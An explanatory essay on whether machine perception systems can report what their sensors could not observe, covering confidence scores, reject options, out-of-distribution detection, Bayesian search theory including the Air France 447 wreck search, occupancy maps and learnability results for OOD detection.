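# Whether machine perception systems can report the limits of their own coverage

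## What a perception system would have to report

Machine perception is the automatic interpretation of sensor data. Software takes in a photograph, a radar return or a medical scan and produces a description, such as a box around a pedestrian or a label on a shadow in a lung. In most current systems the software is a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled examples instead of writing its rules by hand. People act on the results even when these systems find nothing. A car, for example, holds its speed when its software reports no one on the road. Researchers have spent decades on methods that let a system flag the inputs it is likely to get wrong. It is harder to determine whether those methods can also support a report that nothing is there.

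An overhead photograph of a house with an intact roof shows roof tiles whether four people are sitting in the kitchen or the house is empty. If everything outside is also the same, including any cars in the drive, the two photographs match pixel for pixel. Any program that works on the photograph alone is a function $f$ of the image $x$, so if $x_{\text{occupied}} = x_{\text{empty}}$, then $f(x_{\text{occupied}}) = f(x_{\text{empty}})$. This holds whether $f$ computes a label, a confidence or a measure of strangeness, and however many photographs it was trained on.

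In both versions the result is a non-detection, meaning that the system reports nothing at a place, whether or not anything is there. A non-detection is a false negative, or miss, when something of interest is present, which is true only in the version with the occupied house. A log of the system's output contains every non-detection, but identifying the misses requires information from outside the image.

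### Three reasons for finding nothing

Suppose the software searches for people and was trained on photographs of them standing or walking in daylight. A man lying in the yard under a foil blanket reflects plenty of light and covers hundreds of pixels, but he is an unfamiliar object because the pattern of those pixels is unlike anything in the training set.

In a weak-signal case, the object is in the data but is too small, dim or degraded for the software to pick out. For example, a woman at the far end of a garden may be standing, like the people in the training photographs, but at dusk and from a high aircraft she appears as only four grey pixels.

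The camera received no signal from the people in the kitchen, from someone just outside the frame, or from someone who arrived ten minutes after the exposure. It also received none from someone whose body heat would show in infrared, because it records only visible light. All of them are outside the sensor coverage, which is the part of the scene, in space and time, from which usable signal reached the sensor.

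The cases can be told apart by how much the pixels would change if the person were not there. For the man under the blanket, they would change a lot. For the woman at dusk, they would change a little, perhaps by less than the camera's noise, and as the aircraft climbs this weak signal gradually becomes no signal. For the people in the kitchen, the pixels would not change at all, so a better algorithm could not detect them because the camera recorded no difference.

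### From an image to a confidence

A classifier sorts an image into one of a fixed list of classes. The image enters as a grid of numbers, the layers of the network turn the grid into a shorter list of numbers called features, and the last layer turns the features into one score per class, the logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits $z_k$ into positive shares that add up to one:

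$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the logits are 4 for "intact roof", 1 for "damaged roof" and 0 for "open ground", the shares are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The software reports an intact roof with a confidence of about 0.94. If the top logit rises from 4 to 6, the confidence rises to 0.99.

A softmax classifier assigns each class a share, and the shares add up to one even when the input belongs to none of the classes, because "none of these" is not an option. The exponential in softmax also magnifies small differences between logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. This confidence measures how far one class leads the others, so on its own it is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

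An object detector has to report where objects are as well as what class they belong to. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025), a detector usually produces about a thousand candidate predictions per image, each a box with class scores, and discards those below a confidence threshold. Many designs then remove duplicate boxes around the same object. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on test images of the known classes. Anything left without a box counts as background, which covers everything the detector learns to ignore, including objects nobody labelled.

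A confidence of 0.92 applies to one box, so it doesn't imply a 0.08 chance that the detector missed somebody. If the yard holds four people and the detector finds one of them, its output can be identical to the output for a yard with one person in it. When no box passes the threshold, there is no confidence score at all. Methods that score boxes for unfamiliarity have the same gap, since they also need a box that passes the threshold. Montoya and colleagues checked the standard benchmark for such methods and found that in one part of it, with one common detector, 59% of the images had no prediction above the threshold. The published scores for that part came from the remaining 40% or so, and objects the detector ignored could not lower them.

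Lowering the threshold would bring back some of the discarded candidates and cause more false alarms. It might recover the woman at dusk, but it can't recover the people in the kitchen, because all thousand candidates come from the same pixels.

### Where the methods came from

The oldest method began with bank cheques and similar documents. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published a design for a machine that read numerals printed in magnetic ink (reprinted in Agrawala, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). The design had one channel for each possible character and another for rejecting ambiguous data. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of outcome (error, rejection, correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He later derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of the optimum system in *On optimum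 recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer 0 and a refusal $\lambda$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so refusing is better whenever $p < 1-\lambda$. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) gives this threshold as Chow's rule. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the machine should refuse whenever its best guess has less than a 90% chance of being right.

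Chow's rule handles the roof correctly if it is given the right probability. Suppose that 30% of the houses in the district have people in them at that hour. The best guess for any one roof is "empty", with a probability of 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the machine gives no answer. But Chow assumed that the statistics of signal and noise were known, and for a person detector they usually aren't. The detector's probabilities come from labelled training photographs, and the labellers could mark only the people they could see. They labelled a roof with a family underneath as a roof with nobody there. The network can then learn to treat roofs as confidently empty, and a threshold on its confidence won't catch the error. The detector also has to decide whether anyone is present at all, whereas the cheque reader had to decide which character was present.

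The reject option has since grown into a broad family of methods. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe such a model as a predictor joined to a rejector, which outputs either the prediction or a special symbol for refusal. In selective prediction, a model answers only where its confidence passes a threshold. Abstention is an explicit refusal to answer because the evidence or the model is not good enough. A detector that returns no boxes has not abstained, and its empty list looks the same whether the yard was easy or hopeless to search.

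Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a model to refuse to answer. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model can't recover the right relation between input and answer, for instance because classes overlap or the measurements omit something relevant. More training data does not always help in these cases. Novelty rejection applies when an input is too unlike the training examples. Selective prediction therefore handles part of the weak-signal problem, when blur or darkness spreads the scores across classes, and part of the unfamiliar-object problem, when an object's unfamiliarity happens to lower the model's confidence.

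A perception system's answer rate is the share of inputs on which it gives an answer. The technical literature calls this share "coverage", which can be misleading. A system that answers on 98 of 100 photographs has 98% coverage in that sense, even if the photographs show only half the district and nothing under its roofs. From here on, "coverage" means how much of the scene the sensor captures.

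Open-set recognition took up the problem of classes missing from the list. It means classifying known categories while marking members of unknown categories as unknown. In 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the task its first formal definition. They argued that returning the likeliest class is not enough, since a standard classifier of the time divided space with a flat boundary and gave a label to every point on either side, however far the point lay from any training example. They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

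$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

If a system trains on ten classes, must identify those ten (its target classes) and meets only those ten in testing, its openness is zero. If testing includes 30 classes instead, openness is 29%, and with 190 it is 68%. Scheirer and colleagues expected openness to approach 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world task.

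Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection starts from the source of the data instead of a list of classes. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if it does not. OOD detection gives each input a score and flags it as unfamiliar when the score crosses a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term. Their baseline used the largest softmax share as the score and treated a low share as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Real digits mostly got higher confidences than the 91% given to noise, so ranking inputs by confidence could separate the two fairly well, even though the 91% itself was misleading.

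Open-set recognition and OOD detection overlap but are not the same. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where the appearance changes but the correct label stays the same. If the known classes are person, car and dog, a llama in the yard is a semantic shift and a natural case for open-set recognition. The man under the foil blanket is still a person, so his case is a covariate shift, which OOD detection is more likely to flag. Neither approach detects unfamiliar objects reliably. Li and colleagues point out that a classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane with high confidence if the airplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

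### How researchers score the methods

Papers on this topic mostly use two measures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a method scores ten photographs for familiarity. The five familiar ones score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and the five unfamiliar ones score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The ten images form 25 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The familiar image has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. That is "good" on a scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered but called debatable.

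FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. With only five familiar photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must be 0.60, the lowest familiar score. The unfamiliar photographs at 0.85 and 0.70 also pass, so FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. If just one familiar photograph, the weakest, scored 0.35 instead of 0.60, FPR95 would double to 80% and the threshold would be nearly useless, but AUROC would fall only slightly, to 0.80.

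Neither measure shows how many unfamiliar objects a detector overlooked. For this, researchers use unknown recall, the share of unknown objects in a test set that a detector finds and marks as unknown. If the test photographs contain ten llamas and the detector draws boxes around two and marks both as unknown, unknown recall is 20%, however well the method ranks its boxes. Unknown recall only counts labelled objects, so it can't account for unknown objects that the labellers left out.

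All these figures describe one collection of test data, and applying them to later data requires a further assumption. Many formal guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration data (the labelled examples used to set the threshold) and later data could be reordered together without changing their joint distribution. Shuffled photographs from one summer's flights over one town nearly satisfy this assumption. It probably fails when a threshold set on photographs from July is used in January, with snow on the roofs.

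### What the pixels leave out

None of these methods can account for the people in the kitchen unless the system also has a model of its sensor. Broken sensors, which Hendrickx and colleagues list among the sources of novel inputs, are a partial exception. A dead camera or a covered lens may well produce an image strange enough for an OOD score to flag, because the loss of signal leaves a visible trace. But an intact roof looks ordinary, and a training set of overhead photographs may contain thousands of them.

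A sensor model can be simple. It needs to record where the camera pointed and when, in which wavelengths and at what resolution, and that visible light does not pass through roof tiles. The software can then mark the area under the roof as unobserved without trying to detect anyone there. For the yard, it can give a detection probability, the chance that the system reports an object that is present. This probability applies under stated conditions, such as a standing adult in daylight, seen from this height. A usable report on the house would read something like "no person found in the yard at 15:10, detection probability 0.9 for a standing adult; area under the roof not observed". The man under the blanket would need a separate detection probability, or a warning that none exists.

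The sensor model can fail too. Software still has to recognise the roof as a roof, and it would report a tarpaulin painted to look like bare earth as ground that the camera had searched. But where the model is right, it provides a detection probability, which the confidence scores do not. An ordinary overhead camera has zero probability of detecting a person under an intact roof, so finding nobody there is no evidence that the house is empty.

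## How much a non-detection proves

Most searches cover some places that the sensor can observe and some that it can't, so an empty result is some evidence that nobody is there. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new information, shows how strong that evidence is. It requires the prior $\pi$, the probability before the search that someone is present; the detection probability $d$; and the false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that the system reports someone where there is nobody.

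A non-detection can come about in two ways. Someone is present and the system misses them, with probability $(1-d)\pi$, or nobody is present and the system raises no false alarm, with probability $(1-f)(1-\pi)$. Dividing the probability of a miss by the total gives

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{no report}) = \frac{(1-d)\,\pi}{(1-d)\,\pi + (1-f)(1-\pi)}$$

*Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives the same formula for the probability that a target is present when a sensor's return stays below its threshold. Clinicians use the complement of this probability, the negative predictive value, to judge a negative test result.

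### One look at a half-hidden district

Suppose a district has 10,000 plots, each with a house and a yard. Of these, 3,000 plots have one person at home, so the prior probability that a plot is occupied is 0.3. Half of these people are in the yard and half are under the roof. The software finds 90% of the people in yards. It also raises a false alarm at 5% of the plots where nobody is in view, perhaps because of a coat on a washing line.

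A system that assumes it can find people anywhere on a plot puts $d = 0.9$ into the formula:

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.03}{0.695} \approx 4.3\%$$

But 0.9 applies only to the yards. At a plot with someone indoors, the system reports a person only by false alarm, with probability 0.05. The detection probability for a whole plot is therefore $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.475$, and the result changes to

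$$\frac{0.525 \times 0.3}{0.525 \times 0.3 + 0.95 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.1575}{0.8225} \approx 19.1\%$$

Roughly one in five plots with no report has somebody on it, but the system calculates about one in 23. The detector performs exactly as specified in both calculations, which differ only in where the specification applies.

The chance that someone is present after an empty result depends as much on the prior as on the observation. If people were at home on 90% of the plots, the same empty result would leave an 83% chance that someone was there. If they were at home on 1%, the chance would drop only from 1% to 0.6%. A report that gives only the final probability doesn't show how much of it came from the sensor, so it is more useful to report the detection probability and the hidden share and let the reader supply a prior. A reader who knows that the district had an evacuation order this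 morning will have a better prior than the software's.

### Looking again from the same angle

Suppose the aircraft returns and takes a second photograph from the same position. The software again misses a tenth of the people in yards and raises false alarms at 5% of the plots with nobody in view. The table counts the plots with no report so far.

| | Before the search | No report after one look | No report after two looks |
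|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the yard | 1,500 | 150 | 15 |
| Person under the roof | 1,500 | 1,425 | 1,354 |
| Nobody there | 7,000 | 6,650 | 6,318 |
| Share with someone present | 30% | 19.1% | 17.8% |

The system that assumes full visibility squares the miss probability and gets $0.1^2 \times 0.3 = 0.003$ for a person missed twice, against $0.95^2 \times 0.7 = 0.632$ for an empty plot with no false alarm. It therefore puts the probability that a person is present at 0.5%. This is about a ninth of its estimate after one non-detection, while the true probability has changed by little more than one percentage point.

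After $n$ looks the true figure is

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.95^n + 0.15 \times 0.1^n}{0.15 \times 0.95^n + 0.15 \times 0.1^n + 0.7 \times 0.95^n}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.1^n$ vanishes much faster than $0.95^n$, and the fraction approaches $0.15/0.85$, or 17.6%. More photographs cannot bring it below that. The lower limit on the odds is the prior odds multiplied by the share of people who are indoors, here $3/7 \times 1/2$. The chance of presence in this district could fall below 1% only if no more than about 2.4% of the people were indoors.

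A system that knows the hidden share will still make this error if it treats the photographs as independent. Suppose it uses the correct plot-wide detection probability of 0.475 and applies the formula once per photograph, each time taking the previous answer as the new prior. After two photographs it gets 11.6% instead of 17.8%, and after ten it gets about 0.1%. The photographs are not independent because the 0.475 is an average over people the camera can nearly always record and people it can never record, and anyone who is indoors for one photograph is still indoors for the next.

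Repeated looks can share blind spots in the software too. If the 150 people missed in the yards were all under foil blankets that the software never recognises, the second look would miss all of them again and the figure would stay at about 19%. A different kind of look can lower the figure much more. Suppose the first overhead photograph is followed by a street-level camera that can't record the yards but finds 60% of the people indoors, with the same false-alarm rate. The chance that someone is present on a plot with no report from either camera is then about 10%, well below the lowest figure that any number of overhead photographs could reach.

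### Effort and detection in search theory

People looking for submarines were the first to work out systematically how much a non-detection proves. According to Richardson's *Search Theory*, the field began with B. O. Koopman and his colleagues in a wartime US Navy research group, and many of its fundamental concepts were in place by the spring of 1942.

One of them is sweep width, which condenses a sensor's performance into a distance. An object's chance of detection usually falls with its distance from the searcher's track, and adding up that chance across all distances on both sides gives the sweep width $W$. A searcher on foot who finds 80% of the objects within 50 metres on either side, and none further out, has a sweep width of 80 metres. If the searcher walks a distance $L$ in an area $A$ without any pattern, Koopman's formula for random search gives the detection probability:

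$$d = 1 - e^{-WL/A}$$

Walking five kilometres in a wood of 0.4 square kilometres makes the exponent 1 and the detection probability 63%. Twice the distance gives 86%, and three times gives 95%. Each extra kilometre adds less, but the probability keeps rising as long as the sweep width is above zero. For a person in a cellar, the sweep width is zero, so the detection probability stays at zero however far the searcher walks. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) includes a proof that, for a stationary target, the true detection probability of an optimal search plan converges to one as search time approaches infinity. This convergence cannot occur if the target is somewhere the sensor has no chance of detecting it.

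The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), a guide to Koopman's work for rescue planners, separates the probability of containment (the chance that the object is in the area searched) from the probability of detection (the chance of detecting it if it is there). Multiplying them gives the probability of success. The guide's detection probabilities depend on the search conditions. For example, the chance of detecting an eight-person liferaft "might be 75%" when searchers look for it by eye, in daylight and clear weather, from an aircraft flying at 500 feet and 120 knots on tracks three nautical miles apart. That figure would not apply to a swimmer, or to the same raft in fog.

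The guide calls an area searched without result a negative clue. If the area had a 60% probability of containment and the search had a 75% detection probability, the guide lowers the containment figure to $0.6 \times 0.25 = 15\%$. That 15% is the chance, as assessed before the search, that the raft is in the area and the crew misses it. Once the search has failed, the 15% has to be compared with the 40% for everywhere else, so the probability that the raft is in the searched area is $15/55$, or 27%. The guide leaves out this division because it keeps the 45% it subtracted as a running total of the chance that the search should have succeeded by now. If that total is high and nothing has been found, the guide advises planners to ask whether they are looking in the wrong place.

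### The beacons of Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Its two flight recorders carried acoustic beacons, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. Two sonar searches also failed. The French accident investigators then asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck probably lay, taking the failed searches into account. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the calculation.

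The analysts represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. For each failed search, they multiplied the weight of every point by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one. The hardest part was estimating the chance of a miss. A calculation based on the beacons' loudness gave the ships at least a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres. The analysts capped this chance at 0.9 because, in their experience, estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' judgement tend to be optimistic. Based on data from earlier crashes, each beacon had an estimated 0.8 chance of surviving.

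If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If anything that destroyed one would also destroy the other, the chance was $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. The analysts weighted the dependent case at three quarters and got 0.77, so they cut the weight of every point near the ships' tracks to 23% of its previous value.

They also doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map, which assumed that neither had worked. In April 2011, after a week of renewed searching, a team found the wreck in a high-probability part of that map, in an area the ships had thoroughly covered. Investigators recovered one beacon, connected it to a charged battery and got no signal.

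Stone (2014) agreed, in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, that a single joint calculation over location and beacon failure would have been better than two maps. A joint calculation could also have updated the probability that the beacons had failed. In the analysts' fully dependent case, the prior probability that both beacons are dead is 0.2. If the wreck lies in the spot searched, the probability of hearing nothing there is 1 if the beacons are dead and 0.1 if they are working. Silence would then raise the probability that they are dead to $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1)$, or 71%.

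The treatment of the surface search is even closer to the roof example. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any debris, which the analysts thought unlikely if the search had gone as reported. They assigned a 0.7 probability that the search had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know. They then replaced the calculated chance of a miss, $q$, with $0.7 + 0.3q$, which can't fall below 0.7 however many flights the crews made. A perception system could include a similar allowance for unknown failures. Its size would be a judgement, as it was here, but omitting it is equivalent to setting the probability of such failures to zero.

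### Empty scans in tracking

Tracking software follows an object by keeping a probability for each place it might be. When a scan detects nothing, the software can lower the probabilities in the part of the scene that the sensor covered, as the wreck analysts did. Engineers call this kind of evidence negative information.

Suppose a tracker gives a probability of 0.6 that a cyclist is on an open stretch of road and 0.4 that the cyclist is behind a parked lorry, where the sensor can't see. A scan with a detection probability of 0.9 on the open stretch finds nobody. The weight on the open stretch falls to $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$, while the weight on the space behind the lorry stays at 0.4. After rescaling, the non-detection has raised the probability that the cyclist is in the blind spot from 40% to 87%.

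*Framework for Network-Constrained Tracking of Cyclists and Pedestrians* (2022) recommends that a tracker process every scan, including empty ones, because a missing expected detection changes the scores of its tracks and helps it drop unlikely ones. This is only safe if the software knows which detections to expect. A tracker that treated the space behind the lorry as open road would take each empty scan as evidence that the cyclist was not there, and would eventually drop the track even though the cyclist was still present. *A sensor data fusion approach for the integration of negative information* (Tischler and Vogt, 2007) therefore combines the tracking filter with a grid that maps visibility. *Split Happens! Imprecise and Negative Information* (2022) uses the boundaries of the sensor's field of view as evidence of where an object was not observed.

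Some trackers use a simpler sensor model. *Probabilistic Visibility-Aware Trajectory Planning for Target Tracking in Cluttered Environments* (2023) assumes a perfect sensor that returns a measurement if and only if the target is in the field of view and nothing blocks it. This handles the lorry correctly, but it sets the detection probability in the open to 1, so a single empty scan would rule out the target being anywhere in the open stretch. The paper presents this as a simplification and notes that its method extends to sensors that can miss a target.

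### Maps with a state for "unknown"

All of these calculations need a record of which places the sensor covered. Robots have had one since the 1980s. Carnegie Mellon University's *Occupancy Grids in 1984* recounts that the university's Mobile Robot Lab had a cheap sonar rangefinder, made for Polaroid cameras, whose 30° beams could not pinpoint an object. The lab therefore mapped locations instead of objects. It divided the robot's surroundings into a grid and accumulated evidence on whether each cell was occupied.

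Modern versions often use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and divide space into small cubes called voxels. The software starts with every voxel marked unknown. For each pulse, it draws a straight line from the sensor to the point where the pulse hit a surface. If ten voxels lie in the pulse's direction and the hit is in the sixth, the software marks the first five as free and the sixth as occupied. Voxels seven to ten stay unknown because the pulse never reached them.

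A single reading can be wrong, so the software usually keeps a probability $p$ that each voxel is occupied. It stores $p$ as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns Bayes' rule into addition. A voxel starts at 0, a probability of 0.5. If each ray that passes through subtracts 0.4, five rays bring it to −2, or a 12% chance that the voxel is occupied. Adding the values this way assumes that the rays are independent, the same assumption that failed for repeated photographs of a roof.

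*OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013), a widely used open-source program for building occupancy maps, explicitly represents free, occupied and unknown space. A plain list of laser hits does not distinguish free space from unknown space, because it has no entries for either the air the pulses crossed or the rooms they never entered. An object detector's list of boxes has the same defect.

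A lidar map made from above the house marks the air over the roof as free, the roof as occupied and the kitchen as unknown. The software can report the position and volume of the unknown space without having learned anything about kitchens. The map may also help find the man under the foil blanket. The detector doesn't recognise him, but if the lidar registers his outline above the grass, the map shows something solid in the yard, which is a reason to look again. The map can't show who or what it is, and it doesn't include anyone who arrived after the scan.

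### What the map has to get right

Ray casting starts from the sensor's position and orientation. An orientation error of one degree shifts the end of a 100-metre ray by about 1.7 metres, enough to mark a strip behind a wall as free when no pulse went there. Each ray also marks every voxel it crosses as entirely free, although it passed through only a thin line of it. If the voxels are large, a ray can pass over someone lying on the ground and mark the space they occupy as free.

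The map also depends on a correct model of what blocks the view. Glass lets a laser pulse through at some angles and deflects it at others, and a mirror can make the software record free space behind a solid wall. The lidar map does, however, correctly mark the space under a tarpaulin painted like bare earth as unknown, but it marks the space under real earth the same way. Software that ignores underground space as irrelevant will therefore also ignore anyone under the tarpaulin.

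Even for a free or visible voxel, somebody has to measure the detection probability under the conditions of use. This is laborious even when the searchers are human. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* claims to provide the first scientifically sound and practical method for determining detection probabilities objectively in its field, where planners had long relied on judgement. For software, statistical guarantees such as conformal bounds on misses count only the people that the labellers of the calibration data knew about. Known objects in the scene can provide a check during the search. In the Air France search, the silent beacons had provided no such check, but the sonar picked up items as small as oil drums on the sea floor, which Stone and colleagues took as confirmation that it was working well.

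### Unknown space in learned models

Since about 2020, many driving and robotics researchers have trained neural networks to predict occupancy directly, often from cameras alone. How these networks treat unobserved space depends first on their training labels. *Humanoid-OmniOcc* (2026), a dataset for humanoid robots, derives its labels from lidar by the ray casting described above. If an occupied voxel blocks the ray to a target voxel, the target gets the label "unknown" instead of "free". Photographs in which labellers marked every roof as a place without people lack this safeguard. A network trained with "unknown" labels will report unknown space in use only if its developers train it to output "unknown", rather than leaving those voxels out of the scoring.

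Many of these networks are instead designed to fill the gaps. *VoxSAOR* (2026) describes the task as a dense description of both visible and occluded regions, and observes that most existing methods give a single fixed answer for each voxel. A prediction for an occluded voxel can be useful, since the far side of a parked van usually resembles the near side. In Bayesian terms, though, it is a prior learned from other streets. If the network predicts empty pavement behind the van, no measurement from there has gone into the prediction, even after fifty frames from a stationary car. A planner that receives the same "free" label for that pavement as for the open road cannot distinguish the observed space from the predicted space.

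Some recent models attach an uncertainty to each voxel. In the examples shown in *Occupancy Learning with Spatiotemporal Memory* (2025), uncertainty is higher for moving, occluded and unobserved voxels than for observed ones. *FreeOcc* (2026), which forecasts occupancy up to three seconds ahead, shows uncertainty growing with the forecast horizon and concentrating on moving objects and distant voxels. Both patterns are desirable, but the evidence is pictures of selected scenes, which don't establish how often a model gives low uncertainty to a place it has never observed. A high score is also ambiguous, since it can result from occlusion, motion or a long forecast horizon.

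A safer design would keep the prediction separate from the visibility record, which ray casting would supply. This is fairly straightforward with lidar. With cameras alone, the software has to estimate the distance to each surface before it can cast a ray, and *SUG-Occ* (2026) lists depth ambiguity among the fundamental limits of camera-based occupancy prediction. If the software places the van two metres too far away, it will mark two metres of hidden pavement as free.

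## What can be proved about recognising the unfamiliar and declining to answer

A record of sensor coverage does not help the software interpret the man under the foil blanket or the woman at dusk, because the camera receives a signal from both. The software has to recognise that an input is unlike its training examples, or decline to answer because the evidence is too weak. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from examples, includes some exact results about when each is possible.

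### Learning from familiar examples alone

In OOD detection, all the training examples come from a familiar source, while the inputs in use come from a mixture of that source and an unfamiliar one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the risk of a classifier $h$ as its average loss on the mixture. If a share $\alpha$ of the inputs is unfamiliar, this is

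$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the average loss on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ the average loss on unfamiliar ones.

The learning algorithm $A$ receives a set $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and returns a classifier from a fixed set $H$, such as everything that a neural network of a given size can compute. It knows neither $\alpha$ nor the unfamiliar source. Its designers can only assume that the problem belongs to some family of problems, each consisting of a familiar source and an unfamiliar one. Detection is learnable for that family if some algorithm satisfies

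$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R^{\alpha}(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every problem in the family and every $\alpha$, where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The algorithm doesn't have to be perfect, only to approach the best classifier in $H$. But $\epsilon(n)$ has to be the same for every problem, so that the designers know in advance how many examples are enough.

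For ordinary classification, results of this kind can hold for any source of data whatever. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is different, using a condition that every learnable family has to satisfy:

$$\inf_{h \in H} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in H} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_{h \in H} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The left side is the lowest risk that one classifier can reach on the mixture. The right side is the lowest risk that two classifiers could reach if one handled only the familiar inputs and the other only the unfamiliar ones. The condition therefore requires that a single classifier can match the pair.

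### When two sources produce the same picture

The condition can fail when the sources overlap. Suppose the familiar source is photographs of people and the unfamiliar source is photographs of llamas. Half the photographs from each source show a clear shape, and the other half, from a high aircraft at dusk, show the same four grey pixels. A classifier that accepts everything except clear llamas makes no errors on people, and one that rejects everything except clear people makes no errors on llamas, so the right side of the condition is zero. But a single classifier must either accept the grey pixels or reject them, with these error rates on the mixture:

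| | Llamas are 10% of inputs | Llamas are 90% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the grey pixels | 5% | 45% |
| Reject the grey pixels | 45% | 5% |

The right choice depends on how common llamas are, and a training set of photographs of people gives no information about that. An algorithm that tosses a coin has an expected error rate of 25% in both columns, 20 percentage points above the best, and adding more photographs of people would not change any of these numbers.

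Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable over the family of all possible problems if $H$ offers more than one way to divide inputs into familiar and unfamiliar. They prove a very similar result for AUROC, so dropping the threshold and asking only for a good ranking doesn't help.

Detection can fail even if no picture comes from both sources. For example, a million possible pictures might be half familiar and half unfamiliar, all equally common within their source and arranged without any pattern. A training set of 10,000 examples then contains at most 2% of the familiar pictures. The algorithm must either accept pictures outside that set, including every unfamiliar one, or reject them, including at least 98% of the familiar ones.

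If infinitely many pictures are possible, no number of examples may be enough to learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. Fang and colleagues proved this, under mild conditions, for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a limit on flexibility that normally makes ordinary classification learnable. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) extended the result to classifiers without this limit. They also proved that, if a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, no algorithm can get its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on every problem where familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a program that accepts everything.

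Fang and colleagues also show that, for problems without overlap, a large enough neural network makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels per pixel has about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible forms. But in the worst case the algorithm would have to be trained on nearly all the familiar ones, so the theorem offers little practical assurance.

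### Assumptions that make detection possible

Real pictures have patterns, and the positive results depend on assuming one. The simplest assumption is a gap, where every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, measured in pixels or in a network's features. An algorithm can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate.

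The number of examples needed depends on how scattered the familiar inputs are. If they form ten equally common clusters, each small enough for one example to cover, 29 examples bring the expected share of rejected familiar inputs below 5%. With a thousand such clusters, it takes about 3,000. Any given problem has some number of examples that is enough, but if nobody knows how many clusters there are, no number fixed in advance is enough for every problem.

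Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if one sample size works for the whole family of problems. It is non-uniformly learnable if the algorithm always finishes with a good detector but the number of examples has no common limit. This distinction turns several of the negative results into positive ones:

| What the designers assume | Sample size may vary with the problem | One sample size for all problems |
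|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known size | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the density of one source can change | Possible | Possible if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known size |
| No overlap, and familiar inputs that occupy a convex region (one without dents) in two or more dimensions | Impossible | Impossible |
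| The same, and the familiar source has a probability density | Possible | Impossible |

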